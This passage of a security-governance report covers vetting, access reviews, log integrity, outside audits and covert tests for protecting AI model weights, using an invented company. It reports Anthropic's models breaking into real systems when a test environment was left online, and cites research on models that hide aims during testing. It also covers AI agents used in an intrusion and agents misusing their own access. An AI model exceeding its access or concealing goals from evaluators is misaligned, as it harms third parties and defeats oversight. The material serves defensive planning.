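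After matching accounts to people, Northmere traces the permissions those accounts inherit from groups. Dana's account directly belongs only to the server operators group. That group might belong to a larger infrastructure group, which might belong to a third group that can read the checkpoint folder. Her manager would see only "server operator" and approve the membership. The auditor avoids this mistake by starting with the weights. She lists every account and group that can read them, then replaces each group with its members until only people and programs remain. Next, she does the same for everyone who can change those groups or replace a member's security key.

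She also looks for pairs of permissions that are dangerous together, such as requesting and approving the same copy, or writing a filter change and signing it as the reviewer. To keep the roles that hold these permissions separate, Hu and colleagues require that neither role inherit the other's permissions and that no third role inherit from both. She can easily find someone who belongs to both roles directly, but she is more likely to miss a manager's role that combines them.

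Some access should end unless someone renews it. Under *Personnel security*, an Australian Signals Directorate template for describing a system's security, privileged access ends after 12 months unless someone revalidates it, and accounts are disabled after 45 days without use. A manager who ignores a renewal request then causes an inconvenience instead of leaving a dangerous permission in place. Northmere would have to exempt its emergency accounts from the 45-day rule because staff test them only twice a year.

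### How many accounts to inspect

In an organization with 1,200 personal accounts, software can match every account to records, but a person has to judge whether each holder's job requires each permission. If that takes half an hour per account, reviewing all of them takes 600 hours, so auditors often inspect a random sample instead.

If 5 percent of accounts have a fault, the chance that a randomly chosen account is sound is 0.95, and the chance of finding at least one fault among *n* accounts is about 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 59 accounts, that chance reaches 95 percent. If all 59 are sound, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of accounts are faulty.

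But nearly 5 percent of 1,200 accounts is almost 60 faulty accounts, and one could be enough to lose the weights. Suppose only four accounts are faulty. The chance that a sample of 59 misses all four is:

(1,141 ÷ 1,200) × (1,140 ÷ 1,199) × (1,139 ÷ 1,198) × (1,138 ÷ 1,197) ≈ 0.82

The auditor has only about an 18 percent chance of finding any of the faulty accounts. To raise that to 95 percent, she would have to inspect 632 accounts, more than half the company's total. If only one account were faulty, she would have to inspect 1,140 to have the same chance of finding it.

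These figures hold only if she recognizes every fault she sees. If she notices only 80 percent of them, checking 59 accounts gives her about a 91 percent chance of finding a fault when 5 percent are faulty, and she needs to check 74 for a 95 percent chance. She also has to choose the accounts at random herself, because a manager would probably choose tidy ones.

Northmere should inspect all 80 accounts in tiers 3 to 5, where one mistake could expose a complete training method or the weights. It can sample tiers 1 and 2, where a fault usually exposes ordinary records or a single technique. Sampling 59 accounts from each brings the total to 198, which would take about 99 hours to inspect.

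Northmere cannot decide who gets a full inspection by assigned tier alone. An office worker who has read access to a checkpoint by mistake is still in tier 1, so the auditor would probably never select her account for inspection. Northmere must also fully inspect everyone found by the search that starts from the weights and works outward, whatever their tier. In the earlier open-folder example, that search would have returned 64 people instead of 4 and exposed the mistake immediately.

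### Reading the logs

An entitlement review shows which permissions Tomas had, but auditors need a log to see what he did with them. The log must be protected from changes by Tomas or anyone using his account.

In one common design, software gives each log entry a short digital fingerprint computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to compute the fingerprint of entry 501. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the system also sends the latest one every few minutes to a computer that a different team runs. If someone then rewrites older entries, the recomputed fingerprints won't match the copies on that computer.

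This makes tampering visible but can't recover a deleted entry, so the second computer should keep a full copy too. Neither measure helps if an administrator turns logging off before he acts. Northmere therefore raises an alarm when an important system unexpectedly stops sending log entries.

File-access logs are not enough for AI systems, which is why Just Security recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs too. HITRUST, an organization that certifies security programs, also lists logging and monitoring of inputs and outputs in its AI assessment. For each exchange with a restricted model, Northmere records:

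- the person, and any agent acting for that person;
- the model version, its standing instructions and the safeguards in force;
- the input and the output;
- the files the model read and the tools it used;
- the approval, if the action needed one.

If a log leaves out the input and output, it might show only that an engineer sent 40 questions to a research assistant, and an investigator couldn't see that the answers together describe a training method the engineer had no permission to read.

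Recording this much intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. If Northmere's 1,200 people each send 50 questions a day, 90 days of logs contain 5.4 million exchanges. Some will include details of an illness or a complaint about a manager. The log is also a target for theft, since it may contain the dangerous answers that the company's safeguards are meant to withhold.

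Northmere can reduce the harm by storing the content separately from the basic record of who used which model and when. It keeps the basic record for two years and the content for 90 days, or longer for work with restricted models. Two people must agree before anyone opens the content, and the system logs what they read. But some evidence will be gone if suspicion arises late. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year, so an investigator with only 90 days of records would have missed most of the copying.

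The auditor begins with the few actions that could do the most damage. She matches every copy of the weights, every weakened safeguard and every new custodian permission to an approval. She also checks that each action stayed within its approval, since someone with permission to copy one file could copy two. Then she compares how much data left the weights servers with the total size of the approved copies. A difference could mean that someone found a way to move data out that the copy log does not record.

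Auditors can also use logs to see whether the second person checks requests before approving them. If the approval screen opened at 2:14:07 and Ines approved the copy at 2:14:09, she could not have compared it with the week's plan. If she approves 30 percent of requests this quickly, it would be reasonable to give her fewer requests or more time before considering discipline. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that she checked, because she may have been away from her desk.

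To audit ordinary use, the auditor takes a random sample of sessions and checks whether each fits the person's work. Staff should know that this happens and what the company looks for. They should also get a chance to explain any session that seems out of place, because an engineer who read another team's logs at midnight may have been helping with a failure.

### Checking the vetting records

An employee can have exactly the permissions her job requires and use them properly even though nobody completed her background check. For each of the 80 people in tiers 3 to 5, the auditor therefore looks up when access began, when the checks for that tier ended, and who made the decision. If access came first, the auditor looks for proof that the extra controls for provisional access were in place.

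The auditor also checks whether each person's vetting tier matches their current job. Thiergart and colleagues require a yearly review of tiers, without which someone could be fully vetted only for the job they held two years ago. Under their rescreening intervals, a custodian last screened 15 months ago is two months overdue, while an office worker at the lowest level who was screened at the same time has three months left.

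For most files, the auditor needs only the dates, the result and the name of the decision-maker, not private details such as an employee's debts or relatives abroad. But this information doesn't show whether the check was done well. In the Opexus case, according to Intelligence Community News, background screening should have caught an earlier public conviction. A second trained adjudicator should therefore reread a few complete files each year, with permission to see the private details, and repeat some of the searches.

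Contractors need the same treatment. A supplier's statement that it vets its staff is weak evidence about any particular account holder, so Northmere should ask for the date and type of each person's check.

### Why reviews fail

Managers often have good reasons to approve everything. Suppose a manager has 12 employees with 40 permissions each. At 15 seconds per permission, reviewing all 480 takes two hours, while "approve all" takes one click. Removing a permission may stop someone's work the next morning, but keeping it rarely causes a problem that anyone traces back to the manager.

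Northmere can make the honest choice easier by showing managers only the permissions that are powerful, new or unused. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes reports of unused access that could supply part of this list. If this cuts the 480 lines to 30, the manager can spend two minutes on each and finish in an hour. The list should also use plain words, because "Can copy unreleased models" will get more attention than a group's internal name.

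Another failure is a log that covers only the company's own systems. In the Claude Mythos Preview incident, outsiders reportedly got in through a contractor's environment, which a review of Anthropic's own systems might not have covered. An auditor can list every supplier that can reach a restricted model and check when each last sent a log entry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* likewise has auditors ask how a company that buys AI services assesses its suppliers. Northmere should require suppliers by contract to provide logs, because a supplier may refuse to share them after an incident.

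Even a thorough audit achieves little if nobody fixes the faults it finds. If auditors report 20 faults a quarter and teams repair 15, 40 will be open after two years. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommend assigning each finding to a person or team, setting deadlines, and checking that repairs worked. They also recommend studying past reports for recurring problems. If audits find the same folder shared with the wrong group three times, Northmere should change who can share it instead of just removing the group's access again.

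The deadline for fixing an audit finding should depend on the harm it could cause. Northmere might allow an hour to close a route to the weights and a month to remove an unused permission to read office files. If a team misses the deadline for a serious finding, the finding should go to someone senior enough to halt the team's other work. An outside certificate does not replace this follow-up, because Northmere's own staff still have to fix the problems.

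### Measures worth tracking

A company that reports "100 percent of access reviews completed" has measured only whether managers clicked. More useful measures count what changed:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke | From departure until the last session and key stop working | An average can hide one account left open for months |
| Share of entitlements removed | Permissions removed, divided by permissions reviewed | A low share may reflect careful granting or careless review |
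| Unused powerful permissions | Those idle for 90 days, divided by all powerful permissions | Emergency permissions should be idle |
| Matched actions | Weight copies and safeguard changes with a valid approval, divided by all that appear in the log | Actions that nobody logged do not count |
| Overdue vetting | People past their screening date, by tier | A check done on time may still be poor |
| Overdue findings | Open faults past their deadline, by severity | A team may close a finding without fixing it |

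Suppose 180 workers leave Northmere in a year, and it closes 179 of their accounts immediately but leaves one open for 540 days. The average delay is three days, the same as if every account had closed three days late. Reporting the median and the longest delay distinguishes the two cases.

Auditors can interpret the share of permissions removed in a review only after a second check of those that were approved. If managers reviewed 48,000 permissions and removed 480, or 1 percent, an independent reviewer could examine a random sample of 200 approved permissions. If she finds one that should be removed, the managers probably reviewed the permissions properly. If she finds 20, about 4,750 unneeded permissions remain across the company, and the managers missed most of what they should have removed.

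Northmere should not set a target for removals, because managers could meet it by taking away permissions that people need. It can watch for this by counting how many removed permissions it has to restore within a month. If that number rises, honest staff are losing working time because of the reviews.

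## Independent audits and covert tests

Northmere's own auditors work for the executives whose controls they check, so customers and regulators have reason to want an outside opinion. Outsiders can examine the company's rules and records, which mainly shows whether it does what it has promised. To learn whether keeping those promises would stop a particular kind of intruder, they can run a covert test, in which they try to get past the controls without warning the staff.

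### What an auditor's statement covers

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm checks a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A *Type I* report covers the design of the controls on one date. A *Type II* report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

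For a Type I report on Northmere, the auditor might confirm that on June 30 the system required a second custodian to approve each copy of the weights. For a Type II report, she would also check a sample of the copies made since January for those approvals. Only the Type II check could reveal that someone had switched the rule off in March.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews how well those controls work. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, one of which is screening staff. A company may leave out a control if it gives a reason, and the standard does not specify how thorough the screening must be. Two certified companies could therefore vet their engineers very differently.

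| | Scope | Period | Evidence | Who pays | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Systems the company names | One date | Rules, settings, interviews | The company | Customers who accept confidentiality terms |
| SOC 2 Type II | Systems the company names | Usually 3 to 12 months | The same, plus samples of records | The company | Customers who accept confidentiality terms |
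| ISO 27001 | The part of the organization named on the certificate | Three years, with yearly checks | Documents, interviews, samples | The company | Anyone may see the certificate, but rarely the audit report |
| Government inspection | What the law or license covers | Often one visit, sometimes unannounced | Whatever inspectors can lawfully demand | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The agency, and sometimes the public |
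| Commissioned intrusion test | Systems in the contract | Days or weeks | What the testers manage to reach | The company | The company, which may share a summary |

The first thing to check in a report is its scope. Northmere could get a clean Type II report for the service that sells its model and leave out its research servers, so the auditor wouldn't examine the folder of checkpoints that 60 extra people could open. Companies can also exclude their suppliers' controls, which would leave out a contractor's environment like the one outsiders used to reach Mythos Preview.

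If an auditor samples 25 new hires and finds one who got access four days before his background check ended, she lists the case as an exception but may still give a favorable opinion. A customer who reads only the opinion would miss the exception.

In financial auditing, the *audit expectation gap* is the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers expect of them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a related problem with AI. It calls a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not justify the inference from observation to claim. For example, a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that does not have that aim.

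Seth and Sankarapu's reasoning about models also applies to people. A disloyal custodian who behaves well during the audit leaves the same records as a loyal one. An auditor can therefore confirm that Northmere screened all its custodians on time, but not that all of them are trustworthy, and a customer should not treat her report as confirmation that they are.

### What AI developers have published

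Anthropic and OpenAI advertise SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certification for their commercial services. Google has both for the cloud business through which it sells its models, and it also publishes a SOC 3 report, a short version of the SOC 2 report for the public. Customers generally have to accept confidentiality terms before they can read a full SOC 2 report, so outsiders know that these audits took place but not what exceptions the auditors found.

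The audits probably cover staff vetting in part, because SOC 2 auditors commonly check whether new hires went through the screening the company promised. The company decides how much screening to promise, so Northmere could pass with only a criminal-record check on its custodians. None of the three developers appears to have published an audit of how it decides trusted access applications, and a clean SOC 2 report would not show that it decides them well.

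These reports also can't place a developer on RAND's scale, since the SOC 2 criteria don't specify which attackers the controls should stop. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on various standards, including SOC 2, a NIST catalog of controls and RAND's report. Customers therefore have no common measure for comparing developers.

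A developer could fill much of this gap by giving an auditor specific statements to test. Northmere might state that it rescreened every custodian within 13 months and that each approval for its most permissive model was backed by the evidence required by its rules. The auditor's findings would fit on one page, which Northmere could publish without helping an attacker.

### Who checks the checkers

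Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may hope to be rehired next year. Trusting companies to check themselves instead has a poor record. Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules for RAND in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defense contracting. Health officials at first relied mainly on self-assessments to judge whether providers protected patient data. When they began to audit a sample, they found widespread noncompliance. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor sign-in. It now requires outside assessments of many contractors.

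The defense contractor MORSECORP told the Pentagon that its security scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025, the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

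Outside checks can fail as well. Businesses that take payment cards must have approved vendors scan their systems for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested such scanners on an online shop they had built with 35 known flaws. None of the six scanners fully complied with the card industry's guidelines, and some of them certified shops that still had serious weaknesses. This may be partly because a scanning company that refuses to certify a customer risks losing it to a more lenient competitor.

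Government inspectors don't depend on the company's business, but they may be too few. The health department's staff for investigating such cases fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while complaints rose. Slow authorizations in the federal program that approves cloud services led some agencies to use unapproved ones. A new inspectorate for AI companies would have the same trouble if it had a broad mandate and a small staff.

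Mitch and colleagues also found that auditors often act as advisers, helping companies understand what a general requirement means for them. This helps a small company without a security team, but it becomes a problem if the auditor later judges a control that she designed. The rules for ISO certification bodies forbid them to advise a company on its management system and then certify it, and Northmere could apply the same rule to anyone who audits its access controls. A committee of Northmere's board should also hire the auditor, since the head of security has an interest in a mild report.

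Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to tell which of these systems makes companies safest, so their findings are better evidence of how checks fail than of how well they work.

### Fictitious applicants

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has tested three times whether someone with no legitimate need could buy dangerous radioactive material. Buyers need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that licenses on its behalf.

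| Report | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two fictitious companies applied for licenses | One got a license within 28 days. GAO withdrew the other application after the state planned a site visit. |
| 2016 | Three fictitious companies applied for licenses | Regulators refused two and licensed one. |
| 2022 | Fictitious companies showed forged licenses to two vendors | Both vendors sold the material. GAO turned the shipments away on delivery. |

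After the 2007 test, the commission tightened its review of new applicants. In 2016, officials visited the sites and refused two of the three companies, but an official licensed the third after accepting its assurances about its planned security. GAO then got two vendors to agree to sales that together reached a more dangerous category than the license was meant to allow.

In the 2022 test, the quality of the licensing review no longer mattered because the vendors did not have to confirm with the regulator that a license for this quantity was genuine. An approval protects little if the person relying on it cannot check it against the issuer's records. An AI developer should look up an approval in its own database each time someone uses a restricted model, and never accept a letter or screenshot as proof. It should also add up the approvals that one owner controls.

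GAO's tests are too small to measure how often fraud succeeds. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 percent. The tests were still enough to show that the weakness existed, which Congress needed to know.

*Global Shell Games* (2012) describes a much larger test by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and preferred to stay anonymous, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call on such firms to identify their customers. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

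The researchers randomly varied what the emails contained to see which details changed the response. Mentioning the international rules made firms no more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. An offer to pay extra for confidentiality made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms replied less often to emails that suggested a link to terrorism. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in wealthy countries such as the United States.

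These percentages describe only the firms that replied, and some of the others may have stayed silent because the request looked suspicious. Replying to an email is also an early step, and a firm might have asked for a passport later. But the finding about money is a warning for AI developers, whose sales staff may push to approve a large customer quickly.

### Testing a developer's own admissions

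A developer can run a similar test lawfully because it can consent to the deception of its own staff. Northmere submits 60 test applications over six months to learn how well it screens applicants for its trusted access program. Half come from people or organizations that meet the published requirements, and half from ones that do not. The test includes qualified applicants because a reviewer who refused everyone would otherwise appear perfect.

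Northmere also borrows the random variation, so 15 of the 30 unqualified applications mention the prospect of a large contract and the other 15 do not. If reviewers admit six of the first group and one of the second, commercial pressure is probably affecting their decisions. With groups this small, the test would miss a modest effect.

To keep the test lawful and safe, Northmere sets some conditions:

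- A senior executive and a lawyer approve the plan in writing, and a few named people can stop it at any time.
- The testers are real people who have agreed to take part and who use their own identity documents. Nobody forges an official document or borrows another company's name.
- The outside firm that verifies identities agrees in advance. It tests its own detection of forged documents separately, with samples that it is allowed to hold.
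- An approved test account opens nothing. The software records the approval but withholds the restricted model.
- Reviewers know that tests take place every year, though not when. Northmere uses the results to repair the process and does not punish someone for a single mistake.

Covert test applications need more care when a government agency helps review them, because knowingly false statements to a federal agency can be a crime. Anthropic, for example, reviews requests for its most permissive cyber tier together with the US government. A developer with such an arrangement should leave that tier out of its covert tests or get the agency's agreement first.

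If reviewers admitted 4 of the 30 unqualified applicants and refused 9 of the 30 qualified ones, Northmere would have learned that it refuses qualified applicants more often than it admits unqualified ones. It should then review each refusal before making its rules stricter. If reviewers admitted none of the 30 unqualified applicants, the true admission rate for such applicants could still be close to 10 percent. Northmere should repeat the test after it changes the process, as GAO did.

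The same approach works for staff. For example, an authorized tester can ask the help desk to replace a custodian's security key and see whether anyone insists on the full recovery procedure.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, researchers at the startup Cathedral told Anthropic that they had entered its internal business systems. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relaying The Washington Post's reporting, gives both companies' accounts.

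Cathedral worked under Anthropic's *bug bounty* program, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, provided they follow its rules. By Cathedral's account, its AI agents gained access within 12 hours through weaknesses in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models. Cathedral called this a warning to American companies that flaws in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organizations.

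Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. A spokesperson said that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

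Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the program's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, as good research practice requires. Nobody has published the logs that could settle the dispute.

Both companies have an interest in how the breach is described. A dramatic finding is good advertising for Cathedral, which has a $1.4 billion valuation and at least three federal agencies as customers, Tangermann reports. Anthropic has reason to make the breach look small. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who read the draft report at the Post's request, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He added that connected outside software is a hard problem for every company but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

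Even the undisputed facts should concern anyone who vets staff. Salary details could help a foreign recruiter choose which engineer to approach. If a company keeps its vetting questionnaires in the same personnel software, an intruder might also learn who is in debt or has relatives abroad. There is no sign that Cathedral saw such files, but Northmere should store its own questionnaires on a separate system that sales and office tools cannot reach.

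The intrusion also shows why tests a company has not planned can be valuable. When the direct route failed, Cathedral's researchers went through a supplier, as a real attacker would. Intrusion-test contracts often exclude suppliers, because a company can authorize tests of its own systems but not of another company's product. However, staff who detect an uninvited intruder can't tell whether he means well, and they have to take his word for what he copied.

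Developers can keep much of the benefit of uninvited testing by inviting more testers and setting clearer limits. They can agree on joint tests with their main software suppliers, require researchers to stop as soon as they reach a private record, and ask for a log of every action. Restricted models will still attract uninvited testers. Tim Mackey of the software firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge to gain access to it.

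### Auditors and evaluators as operators

People who check a developer's controls need access too. An attacker could use an auditor's list of everyone able to copy the weights to choose whom to bribe. Northmere can have the auditor work on company computers, replace names with staff numbers until she needs to identify someone, and keep the list in the building.

Outside evaluators, who test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, often need much more access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British security think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), sorts their access into three levels. The last column shows where evaluators at each level would fall among Northmere's tiers.

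| Level | What the evaluator can reach | Matching tier at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Requests, answers and basic documents | 2, or 3 if safeguards are off |
| AL2, grey box | Some internal data, and the ability to retrain the model on chosen examples | 3 or 4 |
| AL3, white box | Weights, training data and full development records | 4 through a limited interface, otherwise 5 |

Hurel and colleagues then rate how far each type of access contributes to risks such as theft, tampering and leaked credentials. Permission to change a model's internals gets the worst ratings overall, with high risk for tampering, bypassed safeguards, harmful use and access that continues after it should have ended. Retraining already counts as AL2, so even the middle level can carry high risk. AL1 is also rated high risk for bypassed safeguards, and a leaked evaluation report could show attackers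 where a model is weak.

Giving evaluators copies of the weights also increases the number of people who could lose them. If Northmere gave copies to six evaluators, it would have ten holders instead of four. At the earlier assumed risk of 0.5 percent each, the yearly chance of a theft would rise from 2 to about 5 percent. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

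The framework recommends many of the controls that developers use for their own staff. Evaluators sign in with hardware keys, their credentials expire automatically, and both sides follow a checklist when the work ends. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for screening the evaluators' staff, and the developer's contract requires an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. Hurel and colleagues do not specify how thorough the screening should be. Northmere could apply the checks for the matching tier. A small evaluator without a security team could work on Northmere's premises.

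The ratings rest on the judgment of 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project. The framework leaves out government regulators, so a developer has to decide separately how to handle officials who need similar access.

Strict conditions also have drawbacks. An evaluator with only black-box access may miss a danger that access to the weights would reveal, and a developer could use vetting as an excuse to exclude its critics. Northmere should be able to refuse a particular person for a security reason it states in writing, but an outside arbiter should hear any dispute. The contract should guarantee access for a fixed period, so that Northmere cannot end it because of an unwelcome finding.

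Honest and well-vetted evaluators can still cause harm by mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company found the problem by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Irregular, the testing partner, called for closer cooperation across the industry, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

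Background checks on the evaluators would not have prevented this. Before each test, one person from the developer and one from the evaluator should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and both should sign the result.

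## How these controls fit with other defenses

For most threats to an AI system, one defense works best. A network with no physical route out, for example, would have contained the mistake in Anthropic's tests, but no background check could have caught it. A developer also needs to know what backs up each defense if it fails.

### Which layer stops which threat

| Threat | Layer that should stop it | What takes over if it fails |
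|---|---|---|
| A spy or impostor applies for a job | Vetting | Permissions that keep new staff away from the weights |
| A trusted employee turns malicious | Permissions, with a second person for dangerous actions | Monitoring |
| A thief takes over an employee's open session | Permissions that require a fresh touch of the security key | A physical limit on data leaving the servers |
| An outsider exploits a software flaw | Network isolation | Monitoring |
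| Someone hides a recorder or carries out a drive | Physical security | Monitoring |
| A verified customer asks for help with a crime | Model safeguards | Monitoring, then a ban |
| An honest engineer makes a dangerous change | Permissions | Incident response |
| An AI agent misuses its own access | Permissions and network isolation | Monitoring and shutdown |
| The weights have already left | Incident response | Nothing |

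*Incident response* means finding out what happened, cutting off the intruder and limiting the damage. After a theft of weights, Northmere could end every session, replace its keys, save the logs and warn its customers and the government. It could not get the stolen copy back, so it has to rely more on the earlier layers of defense.

Vetting comes first in only one row of the table. Suppose Northmere relied on vetting alone and let all 1,200 people copy the weights. At the invented risk of 0.5 percent per person used earlier, the chance of at least one theft within a year would be 99.8 percent. Vetting that halved everyone's risk would lower that chance only to 95 percent. If only Northmere's four custodians could copy the weights, the same vetting would lower the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent.

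Dropping vetting would undermine the other defenses, because people run them. A hostile state could send Northmere two applicants who both become custodians and approve each other's copies. Another recruit could join the security team and ignore the alarm. Northmere should therefore vet the people who read its alerts as carefully as those who handle the weights.

### Three barriers and one stolen session

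Suppose an attacker has to get past the sign-in check, the permission check and monitoring, and each stops 90 percent of attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that succeed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that in one attempt out of 20, the attacker has taken over Tomas's session after he signed in. The sign-in check is already complete, his role permits the request, and the activity looks like his normal work. The attacker passes all three barriers together. If the barriers work independently against the other 19 attempts, the total is:

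0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent

That is about 50 times the first estimate, and it raises the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from about 1 percent to 41 percent.

| Defense | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 0.1 percent |
| The same three, with one attempt in 20 passing all of them | 5.1 percent |
| A fourth 90 percent barrier that the stolen session also passes | 5.0 percent |
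| The original three, plus a check that catches 80 percent of stolen sessions | 1.1 percent |

The fourth barrier adds almost nothing because it relies on the same session. Northmere would do better to add a check that does not depend on who appears to be signed in. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a physical cap on the data that can leave the isolated systems holding the weights, to prevent theft even if the other measures fail. The cap applies equally to Tomas, someone using his session and a model acting on its own. A serious drawback is that larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

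### Nuclear facilities

US nuclear plants have combined vetting with other defenses for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for power reactors, *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), brings together access authorization, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and physical protection. The commission reasons that an insider can pick the most vulnerable target and the best moment, so a plant cannot rely on its first judgment of a person.

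The access rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. They cover everyone who enters protected areas without an escort, and anyone whose job lets them affect safety or security electronically, even from another site. Before granting access, the plant checks:

- identity, criminal record and full credit history;
- up to three years of employment, using another source if an employer does not answer within three business days;
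- references from people outside the applicant's family and household;
- the results of a standardized psychological test, with an interview for the most critical jobs or a worrying score.

Checking continues afterwards. Staff learn to recognize worrying behavior in colleagues and must report it. They must also report any arrest of their own. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for guards, reactor operators and plant network administrators. A manager must re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days.

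If the plant denies a person access, it tells them why. The person can add information and ask for an impartial internal review, but cannot enter during the review. Other plants must not admit that person either, even under escort, unless they complete the full authorization process.

*Fitness for duty* covers whether someone can do the job safely today, since even a loyal operator can make mistakes when tired. Plants test for drugs and alcohol, partly at random, and limit working hours for people in key roles, normally to 16 in any 24 hours and 72 in any seven days.

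In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed loosening some of these rules. It would cut the random testing rate for most plant employees from 50 to 25 percent a year and audit plants' access programs every 36 months instead of 24. It would also drop repeat credit checks, which the commission says add little information beyond arrest records and colleagues' observations. The commission estimates that the full proposal would save the industry roughly $45 million to $52 million a year.

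The testing proposal draws on about 35 years of results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plant employees. The results miss anyone who cheats successfully, and 25 to 30 percent of recorded drug-testing violations are attempts to cheat. The commission would let plants test saliva, which staff can watch a person provide. Plants also send disguised samples to the laboratories, and these regularly expose testing errors. AI developers have published no comparable record of which checks on their staff find anything, so they would have trouble justifying a stricter or looser rule.

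The proposal was open for comment until July 27. It was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

Two-person rules are strictest around nuclear weapons. The US military requires two authorized people who each know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Ines could not meet that standard if she approved copies she did not understand. The civilian nuclear sector has been more hesitant. On the two-person rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* criticizes the commissioners for rejecting their staff's advice and shelving the matter indefinitely.

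Sites that process weapons-usable material must also account for it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* sets the loss to be detected at five "formula kilograms", which equals 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium. For the most attractive material in processing, an operator's tests must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of that size within three working days. Operators also analyze trends to detect repeated small thefts.

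Accounting staff must be independent of production, and the system must detect records falsified by any one employee or by certain pairs working together. If the estimated loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the operator must generally stop the related processing until it has investigated, and notify the commission within 24 hours.

### Laboratories that handle select agents

*Select agents* are germs and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register before it can hold them, and its registration covers particular agents, places and work.

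Each person with access to a regulated biological agent needs government approval. In a *security risk assessment*, the FBI searches databases for facts that legally bar someone, such as a serious criminal conviction. The health or agriculture department then approves or refuses the person, and approval lasts at most three years. The regulations count people as having access if they could take possession of an agent, even if they never touch it. Northmere used the same principle when it counted everyone who could read a checkpoint.

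A named official at the laboratory inspects it every year, and government inspectors can arrive without notice. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, must also judge for themselves whether each person is suitable, both before granting access and while the person has it. They need at least three physical barriers and must monitor one of them for attempts to get around it. As with Tomas's session, three doors that open with the same stolen badge would give much less protection than three doors that each need a different credential.

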